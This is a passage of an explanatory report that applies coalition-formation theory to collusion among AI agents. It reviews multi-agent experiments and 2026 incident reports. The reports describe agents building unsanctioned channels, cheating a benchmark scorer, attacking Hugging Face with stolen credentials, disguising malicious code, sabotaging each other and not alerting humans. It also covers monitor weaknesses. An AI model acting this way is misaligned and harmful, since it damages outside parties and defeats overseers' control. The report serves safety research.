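With a factor of 240, a division can still count as approximately stable when an agent is at an average distance of 100 from its groupmates and 0.5 from another group. The five agents on the plane need a much smaller factor, since E would have no reason to leave A and B if it ignored gains of 0.2%. The smallest factor that always works could be anywhere from slightly above 1 to 240.

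The method does better in practice than its guarantee. On the census data that Ahmadi and colleagues used, it did only slightly worse than k-means++, the best of the standard methods. It did better than k-means++ on data designed to make k-means++ fail. Its groups are also compact, in that the greatest distance within a group is at most a constant multiple of what the best choice of m centres would achieve. Approximate stability alone does not ensure this, because random groups can be approximately stable.

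### Preferences that fit together

Sönmez and colleagues' condition, called the top-coalition property, requires every set of agents to contain a group that all its members like best. It can hold with any number of attributes. Suppose groups can have at most two members, and agents prefer closer partners but would rather have any partner than be alone. In any set of agents, the two closest together are each other's first choice. C and D therefore form a pair, then A and B, and E is left alone. No two agents would both gain by leaving their groups to form a new pair.

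In larger groups, the agents closest to one member may be far from another, so there may be no group that all its members like best. This must be true of the nine agents in Bredereck and colleagues' example, because the property would otherwise guarantee them a core-stable division.

Sönmez and colleagues also prove that a weaker property is enough. It requires that the group's members can be put in an order where the first ones have no better option and later ones could do better only with the help of someone earlier in the order.

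Neither version helps with the average-distance rule when the number of groups is limited. Each agent most prefers to be alone, so the top-coalition property holds trivially, but the construction then puts every agent in its own group.

*Coalitional stability under myopic expectations and externalities* (Bonifacio, Fonseca-Mairena and Neme, 2025) extends the analysis to agents who also care how everyone else is grouped. Agents who consider leaving assume that any groupmates they abandon will be alone and that other groups will stay as they are. The result concerns a list of divisions that every agent ranks above all others, though not necessarily in the same order. For any two divisions on the list, each must contain a group that is absent from the other and whose members all prefer the division containing it. If so, the divisions on the list are exactly the core-stable ones.

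For example, agents 1 and 2 might want to run a joint project, and so might agents 3 and 4. Either project would help all four agents but help its own pair more, and running both would ruin them. Everyone's two favourite divisions are then {1, 2}, {3}, {4} and {1}, {2}, {3, 4}, and both are core-stable. Once 1 and 2 have started, 3 and 4 would prefer theirs to be the only project, but they cannot stop the first project and would be worse off if they started a second.

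If agents care first about their own group and use the rest of the division only to break ties, exactly one division is core-stable under the condition. Bonifacio and colleagues prove that the agents can reach it from any starting point through a series of joint moves.

The agents on the plane do not satisfy this condition, because each agent most prefers to be alone. For agents like these, the known guarantees of exact stability restrict the distances instead of the rankings, for example by requiring the agents to form widely separated groups or a steep hierarchy. Aamand and colleagues leave open which other kinds of distance would make an exactly stable division easy to find.

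## What have experiments with language-model agents found?

*Coalition Formation in LLM Agent Networks*, by Dongxin Guo, Jikun Wu and Siu-Ming Yiu, tested groups of language-model agents for Nash stability. The agents often failed to settle, and they settled less often when they had more capabilities to compare. This is the only such test described here, and its figures are hard to reconcile with the paper's own model, so they are weak evidence. Other experiments address narrower questions, such as why agents favour a group, what two agents do with a private channel, and how agents with conflicting goals share a codebase.

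### A coalition game with six agents

The researchers built two agents each on GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3. Each agent has a capability profile, with scores between 0 and 1 for mathematics, factual knowledge and logic. One of the GPT-4 agents, for example, has 0.68, 0.73 and 0.76. A group is as good at each capability as its best member, but larger groups cost more to coordinate. If c_ik is agent i's score on capability k and there are d capabilities, the value of group S is

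$$v(S) = \frac{1}{d}\sum_{k=1}^{d}\max_{i \in S} c_{ik} \;-\; 0.15\,|S|^{1.3}$$

The members share this value equally, so each gets v(S)/|S|.

In each episode the agents received a question and a starting division, and one agent could move per round. The episode ended when nobody wanted to move or after 30 rounds. The researchers then asked every agent whether it would rather be in each of the other groups or alone. They ran 400 episodes with each of six methods, 2,400 in all:

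| Method | Nash-stable episodes | Same preference when asked again | Accuracy of the groups' answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random groups | 28.3% | – | 0.58 |
| Standard prompt | 41.8% | 0.64 | 0.72 |
| Greedy choice of the highest value per member | 52.1% | 0.71 | 0.69 |
| Chain of thought (reasoning step by step) | 58.4% | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| Majority vote over several chains of thought | 62.7% | 0.79 | 0.77 |
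| Coalition-of-Thought | 73.2% | 0.86 | 0.81 |

Coalition-of-Thought, a prompt the researchers designed, tells an agent to list what the members of both groups can do, look for gaps and overlaps, estimate performance and coordination overhead, and only then state a preference. Removing the step about gaps and overlaps reduced stability the most, by 7.8 percentage points.

Mixing models made the groups more accurate but not more stable. With Coalition-of-Thought, groups built only on Claude 3 were stable in 81.2% of episodes and groups built only on GPT-4 in 78.5%, compared with 73.2% for mixed groups. Mixed groups had an accuracy of 0.81, and no single-model group did better than 0.76.

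### More capabilities, less stability

The result closest to the theorems comes from a separate test in which the researchers varied the number of capabilities:

| Capabilities | Accuracy | Nash-stable episodes | Rounds to settle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two | 0.74 | 78.4% | 9.8 |
| Three | 0.81 | 73.2% | 11.4 |
| Four | 0.86 | 68.7% | 13.2 |
| Five | 0.89 | 63.5% | 15.8 |

This looks like the effect of adding attributes in Milchtaich and Winter's model, where agents on a line or a plane want partners like themselves. In this game, though, the profiles describe agents' capabilities rather than their preferences, and agents gain from partners who are good at different things.

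A bigger difference is that every member of a group gets the same value, so all agents rank groups in the same order. Caskurlu and Kizilkaya's theorem therefore guarantees a partition that is both core-stable and individually stable for any number of capabilities.

Nash stability can fail even when agents differ in only one capability, as in Caskurlu and Kizilkaya's example of two agents. In a similar case, a weak agent joins a strong one, which then leaves. A single attribute guarantees stability when agents seek others like themselves, but not when the attribute is a capability and agents share what the group produces.

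Stability may have fallen from 78.4% to 63.5% with more capabilities because the models compare groups less reliably when there is more to weigh, rather than because stable divisions become rarer. The researchers attribute the fall to more complex trade-offs. Stability also fell as agents were added, from 82.3% with four to 57.2% with ten.

### Problems with the stability figures

According to the formula, all six agents are better off alone. Each gets at least 0.51 alone, no more than 0.19 in any pair, and less than 0.05 in any group of three. Larger groups have a negative value. The only Nash-stable division leaves every agent alone, but the groups in the experiment had 2.1 members on average.

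In one episode that the researchers present as a success, agent 1 starts alone and then joins agents 2 and 3, which lowers its value under the formula from 0.57 to 0.04.

"Stable" in this experiment must therefore mean stable under the preferences that the models declared, even if the formula implies different ones. A division can easily pass this test for the wrong reason, since a model that always says it would rather stay makes every division stable. Only one of the 203 ways to divide six agents is stable by the formula, yet 28.3% of the random divisions passed, which a tendency to say "stay" may explain.

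The paper's theorems also give the figures little support. One theorem guarantees a Nash-stable partition if, among other conditions, the models can tell apart any two groups of different value, which requires a margin of error below half the smallest difference between two such values. The researchers put that difference at 0.08, so the margin must be below 0.04, but they measured margins of 0.14 for Claude 3, 0.15 for GPT-4 and 0.22 for Llama 3. The true requirement is even stricter, because agent 1 gets 0.182 with agent 2 and 0.185 with agent 3, which makes the smallest difference at most about 0.003.

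A second theorem allows for inconsistent agents and gives a minimum probability of reaching a stable division. For the main experiment, the researchers calculate it as

$$0.86^5 \times 0.98^{10} \times 0.90 \approx 0.35$$

The first two terms are the chances that an agent answers consistently on five close comparisons and on ten easy ones. Multiplying them assumes the answers are independent, which is doubtful when the same model gives several of them. The last term, which the researchers took from the experiment itself, is the share of consistent episodes that ended in a stable division. Any stability rate above 35% would have agreed with the result, so the observed 73.2% hardly tests the theorem.

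Two accounts of the experiment also differ. Guo's doctoral thesis, *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026), gives the same 41.8%, 58.4% and 73.2%, but as totals for games with 4, 8 and 16 agents. In the paper, those figures are for six agents, and the rates for four and eight agents are 82.3% and 64.8%. Two different experiments would be very unlikely to match to one decimal place in all three conditions, so one of the descriptions is probably wrong.

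Finally, the models date from 2024. The researchers expect newer models to be more consistent and therefore more stable, but they did not test this.

### How consistent are the models' preferences?

A hedonic game assumes that each agent has a fixed ranking of groups. If an agent's ranking changes from one question to the next, the agent can leave its group even though nothing about the agents or the groups has changed. *Coalition Formation in LLM Agent Networks* describes an agent that repeatedly joined and left the same group for this reason.

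Across the five methods that relied on preferences, each additional percentage point of consistency was associated with about 1.4 more points of stability. The researchers conclude that consistency matters more than choosing well. Their data can't separate the two effects, because the prompts that made the models more consistent also brought their choices closer to the formula's ranking.

It is also unclear why the answers varied. The researchers ran the main experiment at temperature 0, which removes nearly all deliberate randomness from a model's output, so the model should almost always have given the same answer to the same prompt. With the standard prompt, it did so only 64% of the time, which suggests that something else differed between the queries.

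Changing the prompt can reverse a model's preference. In 500 games that required looking at most two steps ahead, Guo estimated reversal rates from 1.5% for Claude 3 Opus to 3.1% for Llama 3. Wording can have much larger effects when a choice concerns loyalty to a group.

In *Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group*, Chen (2026) put eight agents at a time into two groups with arbitrary names, such as Blue and Gold. For ten rounds, each agent divided ten points between a member of its own group and a member of the other. Chen then gave each agent a series of separate decisions and measured favouritism as the points it gave its own group's member minus the points it gave the other group's member. The experiments covered fifteen OpenAI models and three Claude models.

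When agents could not keep any points, the group's name alone produced favouritism of about 6 points in the typical model that responded to it. When they could keep points, this fell to about 2, and the behaviour they had seen from others had a larger effect. Seeing ten rounds of that behaviour added between 3.5 and 8 points of favouritism in 11 of the 15 OpenAI models.

To find out why, Chen replaced the real history with invented ones. Agents showed almost no favouritism after seeing everyone share equally, or after seeing their own group favour the other side.

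Preferences like these depend on what the agents have seen, so they are not fixed. They could also reinforce themselves. Agents that see their groupmates favour one another do the same, which gives everyone in the group more reason to stay. A division into groups might then become stable partly because it has lasted.

Chen tested this more directly by letting agents move to a richer group without penalty. The agents did not move on their own initiative, although many built on weaker models moved when the richer group invited them. They behaved as if moving carried a penalty. For the five agents on the plane, even a very small penalty is enough to make a division stable.

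The prompt's wording changed these results considerably for some models. Rewriting the prompt in plain prose cut the effect of history on GPT-4.1 mini from 3.77 points to −0.10. But in the nine stronger models, the effect stayed above 2 points with all four wordings that Chen tried. We may therefore learn little about how agents in general choose groups from an experiment with one model and one prompt.

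### How much do models differ?

Chen found large differences between models, even those from the same developer. History added 7.75 points of favouritism in OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra but less than 0.1 in its GPT-6 Astra, which split the points evenly in 590 of 592 replies. Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5 also split them almost evenly. But Astra responded strongly to an invented history of two hostile groups.

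In one of Chen's tests, an agent had to choose between a groupmate who had been stingy and an outsider who had been generous. Eleven OpenAI models favoured the outsider, and the four smallest favoured the groupmate. A deployment that mixes these models would therefore contain agents that put different weights on group membership and past generosity. Different weights can leave agents without a core-stable division, but Chen measured how agents share points, so the test does not show that they would keep changing groups.

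Copies of one model can behave very similarly. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) reports that when 30 agents started work on a game at the same time, 18 of them created a branch of the code with exactly the same name. In another experiment, Anthropic asked each agent in a swarm to create something impressive, and more than half built either a compiler or a ray tracer, a program that draws realistic images.

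If copies of a model with the same instructions count as one kind of agent, a deployment may have far fewer kinds than agents. Under the average-distance rule, a stable division exists whenever the agents are allowed to form at least as many groups as there are kinds. However, instructions that give copies of the same model different goals or personas can create new kinds.

Whether agents prefer others with similar personas seems to depend on how researchers ask. *Homophily-induced Emergence of Biased Structures in LLM-based Multi-Agent AI Systems* (2025) models ties between agents with several two-valued attributes (social characteristics and beliefs). Experiments summarised in *Gender Dynamics and Homophily in a Social Network of LLM Agents* (2026) found that agents formed ties according to the gender, age, race, religion and politics in their prompts. These findings fit a model in which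 agents prefer to be near others like themselves.

But most studies of such networks ask agents to pick partners from a list. In *Reproducible Social Structure Emerges From Free-Form Interaction Among LLM Agents* (2026), 50 agents with personas and memories could contact one another freely on three social platforms, with no task to complete. Similarity of personality and persona largely failed to predict which pairs stayed in touch, and the language of their first exchange predicted this better. An agent's position in a space of attributes may therefore matter less once agents can talk.

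None of these experiments measures how many independent attributes are needed to describe the models' preferences. The number of attributes in the prompt can't be used instead, because a model may ignore some of them or treat several as one.

### What do two agents do with a private channel?

*COLOSSEUM* (Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) studied agents that are supposed to cooperate on a shared task. In one environment, agents that each have their own skills and available hours divide up software jobs, and they lose points if two of them claim the same job. The other environments involve scheduling meetings and moving patients and supplies between hospitals.

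The researchers measure collusion partly by regret, which is how much more an agent could have earned by choosing differently while everyone else's choices stayed the same. An agent with no regret has no reason to change its choice on its own, so this is the Nash test applied to actions instead of groups. A coalition's advantage is the average regret of the agents outside it minus the average regret of its members. If outsiders could each have gained 4 more points and members only 1, the advantage is 3.

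In the main experiment, Nakamura and colleagues gave two randomly chosen agents a private channel in addition to the public one. In one version, nothing in the prompt encouraged them to collude. In the other, the prompt told the pair to maximise their joint reward. A language model also rated the messages for signs of collusion on a scale from 0 to 5. The researchers compared both versions with runs that had no private channel:

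| Change from runs without a private channel | Channel only | Channel and prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Models in which the pair's advantage rose | 11 of 19 | 15 of 19 |
| Models in which the collusion rating rose by at least 1 | 2 of 19 | 15 of 19 |

The advantage rose in 11 of 19 models, which is close to the roughly half expected by chance if the channel had no effect. The average increase was 0.31, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.52 to 1.19, so the channel may have made no difference to what the agents gained.

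The change in their messages is clearer. The average rating rose by 0.51 (interval 0.35 to 0.71). A model gave these ratings, so the weight this result deserves depends on how well the model rates. When three people rated 36 of the transcripts, their rankings agreed fairly well with the model's on the simplest question, whether collusion had occurred, but less well on two questions about manipulation.

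The private channel did affect actions in one model, GPT-4.1 mini, raising the pair's advantage by 2.18 across 50 paired runs, with an interval from 0.07 to 4.30. Nakamura and colleagues chose this model because it had already shown a large increase, and they describe the result as exploratory. They also note that a private channel gives two agents both secrecy and more opportunity to communicate, and that the experiment can't separate the effects of the two.

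Agents that agreed to collude did not always succeed. Pairs built on the model Kimi K2 planned to favour each other but then passed over better options, even when they could choose first. In the hospital environment, coalitions that included the agent in charge of supplies usually achieved their aims, while those made up only of hospital departments had fewer ways to help themselves.

In all these experiments, the researchers chose the members of the coalition. The results show what a pair does once it has a channel or an instruction, but not whether the agents would have chosen each other or whether either would have left for a better partner.

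### Sharing a forum or a codebase

Anthropic let agents organise themselves more freely. In one experiment, 45 agents looked for security flaws in 15 open-source software projects. Each agent had its own virtual machine, and all could use a shared forum. They reviewed one another's findings, and a separate agent decided which flaws were new and real.

With the model Claude Mythos Preview, the group found 266 flaws while generating 27 million tokens (the units of text that a model processes). Agents working independently found 21 with 6.5 million tokens. But about half of the group's findings were in parts of the code that the independent agents had not been told to search. In the parts that both searched, the two methods used about the same number of tokens per flaw.

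The agents on the forum built tools and specialised in different kinds of flaw. They had little reason to quarrel, because one agent's mistake did not spoil another's work.

Cooperation was harder when the work overlapped. Anthropic asked groups of 10 to 80 agents to form teams and build a fantasy game. Agents built on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.6 edited the same files, but their changes often conflicted and few became part of the finished code. Agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview avoided conflicts mainly by keeping to their own files. In coalition terms, they were close to acting alone, which is sensible when the burden of coordination outweighs its benefits. Only Claude Sonnet 5 agents shared files extensively and still completed most of their changes.

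In another experiment, Anthropic gave agents goals that could not all be met. Three copies of the same model were each told to rewrite the same program in a different programming language, and none of them knew about the others. Anthropic ran this experiment 120 times per model, for four hours each time.

The agents soon assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose. They disabled one another's accounts, wrote scripts that repeatedly shut down competing programs, and disguised their own code as another agent's. With Claude Mythos 5, 98% of runs ended in a truce, though in some, one agent had first locked the others out. Most runs with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or were never settled.

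The theory of group formation does not account for this conflict. There was only one program, so the agents had no other group to join, and a single group is Nash-stable when its members have nowhere else to go. The agents disagreed about what the group should do, as in models where members must settle on a common policy. Each agent had its own ideal policy, and there is no obvious compromise when the program must be written in one language.

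Some of the Mythos 5 agents resolved their conflict by holding a contest to see which language gave the fastest program. They all accepted speed as a single criterion in place of their three incompatible goals, and the losers gave up their original instructions. However, the agent assigned to the language Rust looked for measures that seemed fair but would probably favour Rust.

Agents with competing interests can also collude. Anthropic had between three and eight agents sell the same product, each with the goal of maximising its own profit. They agreed on minimum prices by the third round when they had a private channel, and still matched one another's prices to the penny by watching a public list when they could not communicate directly. A seller in such a market can usually gain in the short run by undercutting the rest, but the prospect of a price war probably kept these agents from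 doing so. The tests of stability for a single choice of group do not take that prospect into account.

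## What do the results imply for collusion among AI agents in a shared deployment?

The theorems assume that agents choose among a limited number of groups by a fixed rule. Few deployments work that way, so what the theorems imply about collusion depends on which assumptions hold. A case from July 2026 helps to check these assumptions. About 1,200 AI agents that OpenAI was testing found a way to exchange messages, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them. About 700 then joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

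Two reports from August 2026 describe what happened. For *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) analysed more than 70,000 messages and files and about 1,300 transcripts of individual agents. Two of them work for METR, which evaluates AI models, and the third for the AI safety organisation Redwood Research. The other is OpenAI's own technical report. Neither report uses the theory of coalition formation, so every comparison with it is an inference.

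### From the model to a deployment

| Assumption | Average-distance model | Deployment | Hugging Face incident |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attributes | Positions that everyone measures the same way | Model, instructions, task, remaining computing budget | One model powered about 95% of the agents, but their tasks and budgets differed |
| Limit on groups | At most m groups | Number of channels, tasks or workspaces, if agents cannot create more | Agents created their own channels |
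| Movement | One agent at a time, into any available group | Depends on each agent's permissions | Any agent that found the message board could use it |
| Membership | Exactly one group | Agents may use several channels at once | Agents could work on several projects through one board |
| Preferences | Similar partners | Similar or useful partners, depending on the work | Mostly useful partners |

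In the last row, which matters most, the agents gathered in one place because other agents had information they could use. If they had only wanted to be near others like themselves, each could have stayed alone.

A simple model of pooled information fits better. Suppose each agent has a 0.5% chance of finding a method that works for everyone, and members of a group share whatever they find. The chance that a group of n agents gets the method is

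$$1-(1-0.005)^n$$

which is about 5% for ten agents and 97% for 700. Everyone prefers a larger group, so the group of all agents is both Nash-stable and core-stable. The number of attributes makes no difference. The instability that a second attribute can cause is therefore no protection against this kind of collusion.

The average-distance model suits other deployments better. For example, agents might have to divide themselves between two shared codebases, with each preferring the one whose other users write code most like its own. Both the second attribute and the limit on groups could then matter.

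### Why agents joined the attack

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test that asks them to break into a piece of software through one specified flaw. Some of the tasks are impossible. Agents that couldn't complete their task looked for ways to cheat, noticed other agents using the same software service, and turned part of it into a message board. OpenAI reports that no model has ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and that these made up 93% of the tasks agents discussed on the board. Many of these agents then attacked Hugging Face, hoping to learn how the test's automated scorer worked.

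Wijk and colleagues found that over 90% of the 533 agents already active on the board when the attack began took part. Two in five agents overall did not join, but many of them were probably not running at the time rather than refusing.

The investigators had AI agents classify the reasons that 100 agents gave in their reasoning during the peak hour for joining. An agent could have several:

| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
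|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions to tasks, or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Exploring whatever turned up | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the software they were supposed to attack | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

Self-interest was therefore far more common than loyalty, although some agents took part because others did. One wrote that the attack was out of scope but added, "task impossible, peers doing it." Wijk and colleagues did not check the classifications in detail, so the exact counts deserve little weight.

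Few agents held back. One recognised the activity as malicious and stayed out of it. Another avoided shutting down or deleting Hugging Face's machines for ethical reasons but kept using its stolen access. A search of the transcripts found three to six agents that considered alerting a human, but none did. Some reasoned that reporting was not their task, some saw no easy way to do it, and some treated the message board as the proper authority.

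OpenAI's partial explanation is that it had trained the main model to be persistent and to work with other agents through an official tool, and that in rare cases during training, agents improvised their own channels and were rewarded for it. Agents were more likely to use the message board if their task was hard or they had more time to reason.

In preliminary follow-up tests, OpenAI found that its usual product instructions and software could make models more than 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym. A deployer may therefore have more influence over agents' preferences than over which coalitions they form.

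### Identical copies stay together

Under the average-distance rule, copies of one model with the same goals are at distance zero from one another, so a group of them is stable no matter how many attributes there are.

Adding a different agent to a group of copies does little to break it up. If n copies share a group with one outsider at distance D, the outsider's dissatisfaction is D and each copy's is D/n. With 20 copies, each copy's dissatisfaction is 5% of the outsider's. The outsider therefore has the stronger reason to leave, and the copies would stay together if it did. Copies can also move as a block, as the crowds on a line do. Diversity elsewhere in a deployment therefore does little to prevent collusion among the copies.

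The incident partly supports this. Agents with the same task called one another "exact duplicates" and formed teams. About ten hours after one agent started the main board, that agent passed its notes to a duplicate with a much larger budget, which then coordinated work by hundreds of others.

But most of those agents had different tasks. They worked together because they faced the same obstacle, so agents do not have to be identical to collude. GPT-5.6 Sol, a second OpenAI model, powered about 5% of the agents involved. That figure depends partly on how many agents OpenAI launched with each model, so it does not show that the second model was less willing to join.

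Copies of a model can also have different goals, as when Anthropic told three copies to rewrite one program, each in a different language. In the July incident, some agents believed they had already spoiled their own chances on the test, which made them more willing to take risks for the other agents. A "kind" of agent must therefore be defined by its goals and situation as well as its model.

### A group can outlast its members

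If no division is stable, agents keep changing groups, but they are still in groups. When n agents divide into m groups, the largest has at least n/m members, so the five agents on the plane always form a group of at least three when two groups are allowed. If any three of them can conceal an error, some group can do so at every step of the cycle.

Instability hinders collusion more when the collusion needs particular agents. Suppose the error can be concealed only if A, B and C work together. They share a group in just two of the five divisions, though they may conceal the error before they separate.

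In practice, a group can also continue because agents leave a record. OpenAI wiped the first message board on 6 July, though its incident leaders had not recognised the significance of what agents were doing there. By 8 July, agents in new runs had built another. On 19 July, agents built on a different internal model found material left by earlier agents and used it to regain administrator access, without needing to meet those agents or make any agreement with them.

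The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found a similar handover in a smaller incident. According to its August 2026 *Incident Report*, AISI ran a cybersecurity challenge 122 times with seven models. In ten runs, agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions against real people or organisations, 17 of them by Anthropic's Mythos 5. One agent publicly offered to collaborate with others on the challenge and left instructions for reusing its accounts, which later agents found and followed.

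AISI deliberately allowed internet access and turned off some safety filters. It also misconfigured some tasks, so agents believed there was no permitted solution. It cannot yet say how likely such behaviour is elsewhere.

Given these cases, replacing agents is likely to disrupt collusion only if the deployer also removes what earlier agents wrote. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (2026) recommends constantly introducing new agents, retiring others and shuffling the rest, so that newcomers who have not learned to collude disrupt those who have. But newcomers to the message board could learn to collude by reading it, and those who arrived during the attack quickly joined it.

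A sudden loss of members may be more effective. Early on 12 July, many agents stopped running at the same moment, and the investigators could not determine why. All eleven agents that an AI analysis had identified as the attack's main coordinators were gone by then or soon after. Activity fell sharply, but the attack had also revealed little about the scorer, which gave the remaining agents another reason to lose interest.

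### Opening and closing channels

If each channel holds one group, the number of channels limits the number of groups, and changing it can make collusion easier or harder. With three channels, the five agents on the plane have a stable division into two pairs and a single agent. With two channels, A, B, C and D form a single group at one point in every cycle. Closing the third channel therefore makes collusion possible if it takes four agents, but if two are enough, closing it at least splits up each pair for part of the cycle.

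The arithmetic is different for agents who pool information. If a deployer divides the 700 agents into 70 isolated groups of ten, each group in the earlier example has only a 5% chance of finding the method, but the chance that at least one group finds it is still 97%. Isolation limits how many agents can use a discovery without reducing the chance that someone makes it.

This example assumes that agents search independently. In the July incident, the agents built on one another's work, and Wijk and colleagues believe that together they reached milestones that even very long-running agents could not have reached alone. If so, isolating agents would also make discoveries less likely.

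A deployer can limit collusion by restricting channels only if agents cannot open new ones. After the wipe, agents started one message board and then, about five hours later, started the main one by a different method. Most agents used the main board, which OpenAI estimates carried at least 95% of the unsanctioned communication through the shared service. The agents also exchanged some files through outside services. They chose to concentrate on one of several channels, as agents would if they wanted the largest possible pool of information.

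### Payments, promises and vetoes

In the basic model, an agent leaves whenever it gains by leaving, but other agents may be able to prevent this. In the division {A, B, E} and {C, D}, for example, E would gain just 0.14 by joining C and D, but its arrival would raise C's average distance by 25.7 and D's by 23.2. If distance had a price, C could pay E 0.2 to stay away, and the division would be stable. A binding promise by E to stay or a right to refuse newcomers would also make it stable.

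The message board shows weaker versions of these devices. Explicit trade was rare, though in one case two agents each agreed to run a process that would protect the other's work. Most agents shared their findings without asking for anything in return, and the investigators saw no sign that agents tried to benefit from others' work without contributing.

Promises seem to have had more influence. Several experiments required a volunteer to risk failing its own task so others could learn something. One agent agreed to take part, then tried to delay by two hours. Another urged it to "please honor commit", arguing that it had little left to lose and that the result would help hundreds of agents. The first agent decided to go ahead, although Wijk and colleagues could not confirm that it did.

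Nothing made that promise binding. After one agent accidentally impersonated another, some agents began attaching digital signatures to their messages, which made the messages harder to forge. A signature helps others know who made a promise, but it does not force that agent to keep it. By the end of 13 July, at least 19 agents had posted the keys needed to check their signatures, and the board held 429 signed messages.

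The agents also used consent to decide what members could do, though not who could join. An agent could announce a plan and wait to see if anyone vetoed it. When one asked whether it should email the owner of a private dataset, another objected that this would manipulate a real person, and the first dropped the idea. But the system was unreliable. One agent allowed only about 40 seconds for objections before going ahead, and others ignored requests to wait.

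### Does diversity protect against collusion?

Eric Drexler argues that varied AI systems need not collude, and that people could use some of them to check others. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* similarly argues that agents built on the same model are more likely to settle on the same strategy without discussing it, and recommends mixing architectures, training methods and providers. It cites a 2025 study by Keppo and colleagues in which using more agents and more varied algorithms reduced collusion among language-model agents.

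The July incident, with its 700 participants, seems to contradict the finding about numbers. The difference may lie in what an agent gains by breaking away. In a simple model of price-fixing, n sellers share the profit equally. A seller that undercuts the others takes the whole profit once, after which the cartel collapses and nobody earns anything. If each seller values the next round's profit at δ times this round's, the cartel holds when

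$$\delta \ge 1-\frac{1}{n}$$

The minimum discount factor (the weight sellers place on future profits) needed to sustain a cartel is 0.67 for three sellers and 0.875 for eight, so larger cartels are harder to sustain. Sellers are tempted to undercut the others, but agents that pool information have no such temptation to defect, because a member that leaves loses access to what the others find. Evidence about price-fixing may therefore be a poor guide to collusion among agents that share exploits.

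Giving agents different goals may not prevent collusion, because they can bargain. Suppose a coding agent would gain 5 and a reviewer would lose 1 if the reviewer ignored an error. Suppose also that the reviewer would gain 5 and the coding agent would lose 1 if the coding agent did a favour in return. Each gains 4 from the exchange, which is possible because they value different things.

Experiments support this objection to some extent. In Anthropic's experiments, competing sellers fixed prices, and some agents with incompatible goals agreed to settle their dispute by a contest. But agents need a way to communicate and some reason to keep a bargain. A reviewer that sees each piece of work only once, and cannot exchange messages with the agent that wrote it, has little opportunity to trade favours. Diversity is therefore a more convincing safeguard when the deployer also controls communication.

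Diversity has a second benefit that does not depend on the agents' preferences. In *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, an August 2026 analysis for the Cooperative AI Foundation, Anderson argues that copies of a model can go wrong together, because a harmful idea may spread from one agent to another or something in a shared environment may affect them all at once. He recommends monitoring agents with a different model, ideally from a different model family.

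The value of using several monitors depends on whether they make the same mistakes. If two monitors each miss 10% of problems, both will miss only 1% if their mistakes are independent, but 10% if they are copies that fail in the same cases.

The METR and Redwood investigation had this weakness itself, because it used GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse agents that included copies of GPT-5.6 Sol. Wijk and colleagues found that the model often adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was reviewing. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to submit a malicious change under a harmless description. One reviewing model did not make clear that this was deceptive. A second suggested that the first might have overstated the problem, partly because other agents on the message board had approved the change. The investigators found no case in which the model had lied, but were not confident that they would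 have noticed.

Anderson does not claim that diversity solves the problem. In his view, a group may lack a safety property that every member has. His example is a hacking group that divided a cyber-espionage campaign into tasks that each looked harmless and gave them to separate Claude agents. The agents did not need to share a harmful goal or even know about the campaign, and different models could have carried out the same tasks.

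He is also unsure how much agents on the message board corrupted one another. An agent was unlikely to find the board unless it was already looking for a way to cheat, so those that did may have been unusually willing to join. That selection would also make the board's users more alike than the tens of thousands of agents OpenAI launched.

### Telling collusion from wanted cooperation

The agents on the message board shared tools, divided up work, passed on notes and warned one another. A developer would welcome all of this on an authorised project. OpenAI says that communication between agents is not inherently a problem, and it trains its models to delegate tasks to one another. A detector based only on close coordination would flag good teamwork as well as the attack.

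Secrecy is also an unreliable test of collusion. Many agents tried to deceive the automated scorer, but the investigators found only rare and weak signs that agents wanted to hide from people. If collusion required trying to hide it from people, most of what happened on the board might not count.

Authorisation and harm, the two parts of the definition used here, are more useful, but whether an action was authorised does not determine how much harm it does. Some agents exchanged ideas about solving their tasks in the intended way. OpenAI had not authorised this, and it would have made the test results less accurate, but it is far less serious than breaking into another company's systems, for which agents used the same channel. An authorised team can also do harm that its principals did not foresee.

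An agent may also not know whose instructions it should follow. Agents that reached the board received assignments from other agents, and the investigators suggest that some may have treated these as legitimate instructions. Nine of 30 randomly chosen agents had received work that traced back to a single coordinator. A system that trains agents to follow such requests on official projects needs some way to make them check whether the sender has the authority to assign the work.

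Anderson points out that preventing one problem can cause another. Agents that defer readily to a group are easier to draw into collusion, but training them to resist others and pursue their own goals may make them more likely to fight. Such training can therefore make a group less stable without making it safer.

### What a deployer could measure

The theory suggests four things worth measuring, although no study has yet shown that they predict collusion.

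One is the number of distinct kinds of agent. If p_k is the share of agents of kind k, the effective number of kinds is

$$K=\frac{1}{\sum_k p_k^2}$$

Ten equally common kinds give a value of 10. The two models in the July incident, at 95% and 5%, give only 1.1. But counting models can miss other important differences between agents. The agents in the incident had many different tasks, and whether a task was solvable seems to have been a better guide than the model to who used the board. A deployer could instead offer agents the same choices between partners or groups and count agents that consistently choose alike as one kind.

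Channels include any place where one agent can write and another can read, whether or not the deployer intended it for communication. To find them, a deployer could leave a harmless marker in each agent's workspace and check which other agents can reach it. The deployer could also measure how long agents take to replace a closed channel. After OpenAI restarted its tests on 7 July, agents needed less than a day to do so.

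The gain from switching is how much better an agent could do by leaving its group. For work with a clear score, this is close to the regret that Nakamura and colleagues measured. A deployer could also run an agent several times from the same point, offer it different alternatives, and record how often it leaves. The payoff an agent expects may matter more than the true payoff. The agents in the July incident had worked out answers that would have earned full marks, but did not submit them because they wrongly thought the scorer would check their methods. Many of these agents might have had a reason to leave if they could have easily reported that a task was impossible without losing marks.

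Turnover is the change in a group's membership over time. If G_t is the group at time t, the overlap between two successive times is

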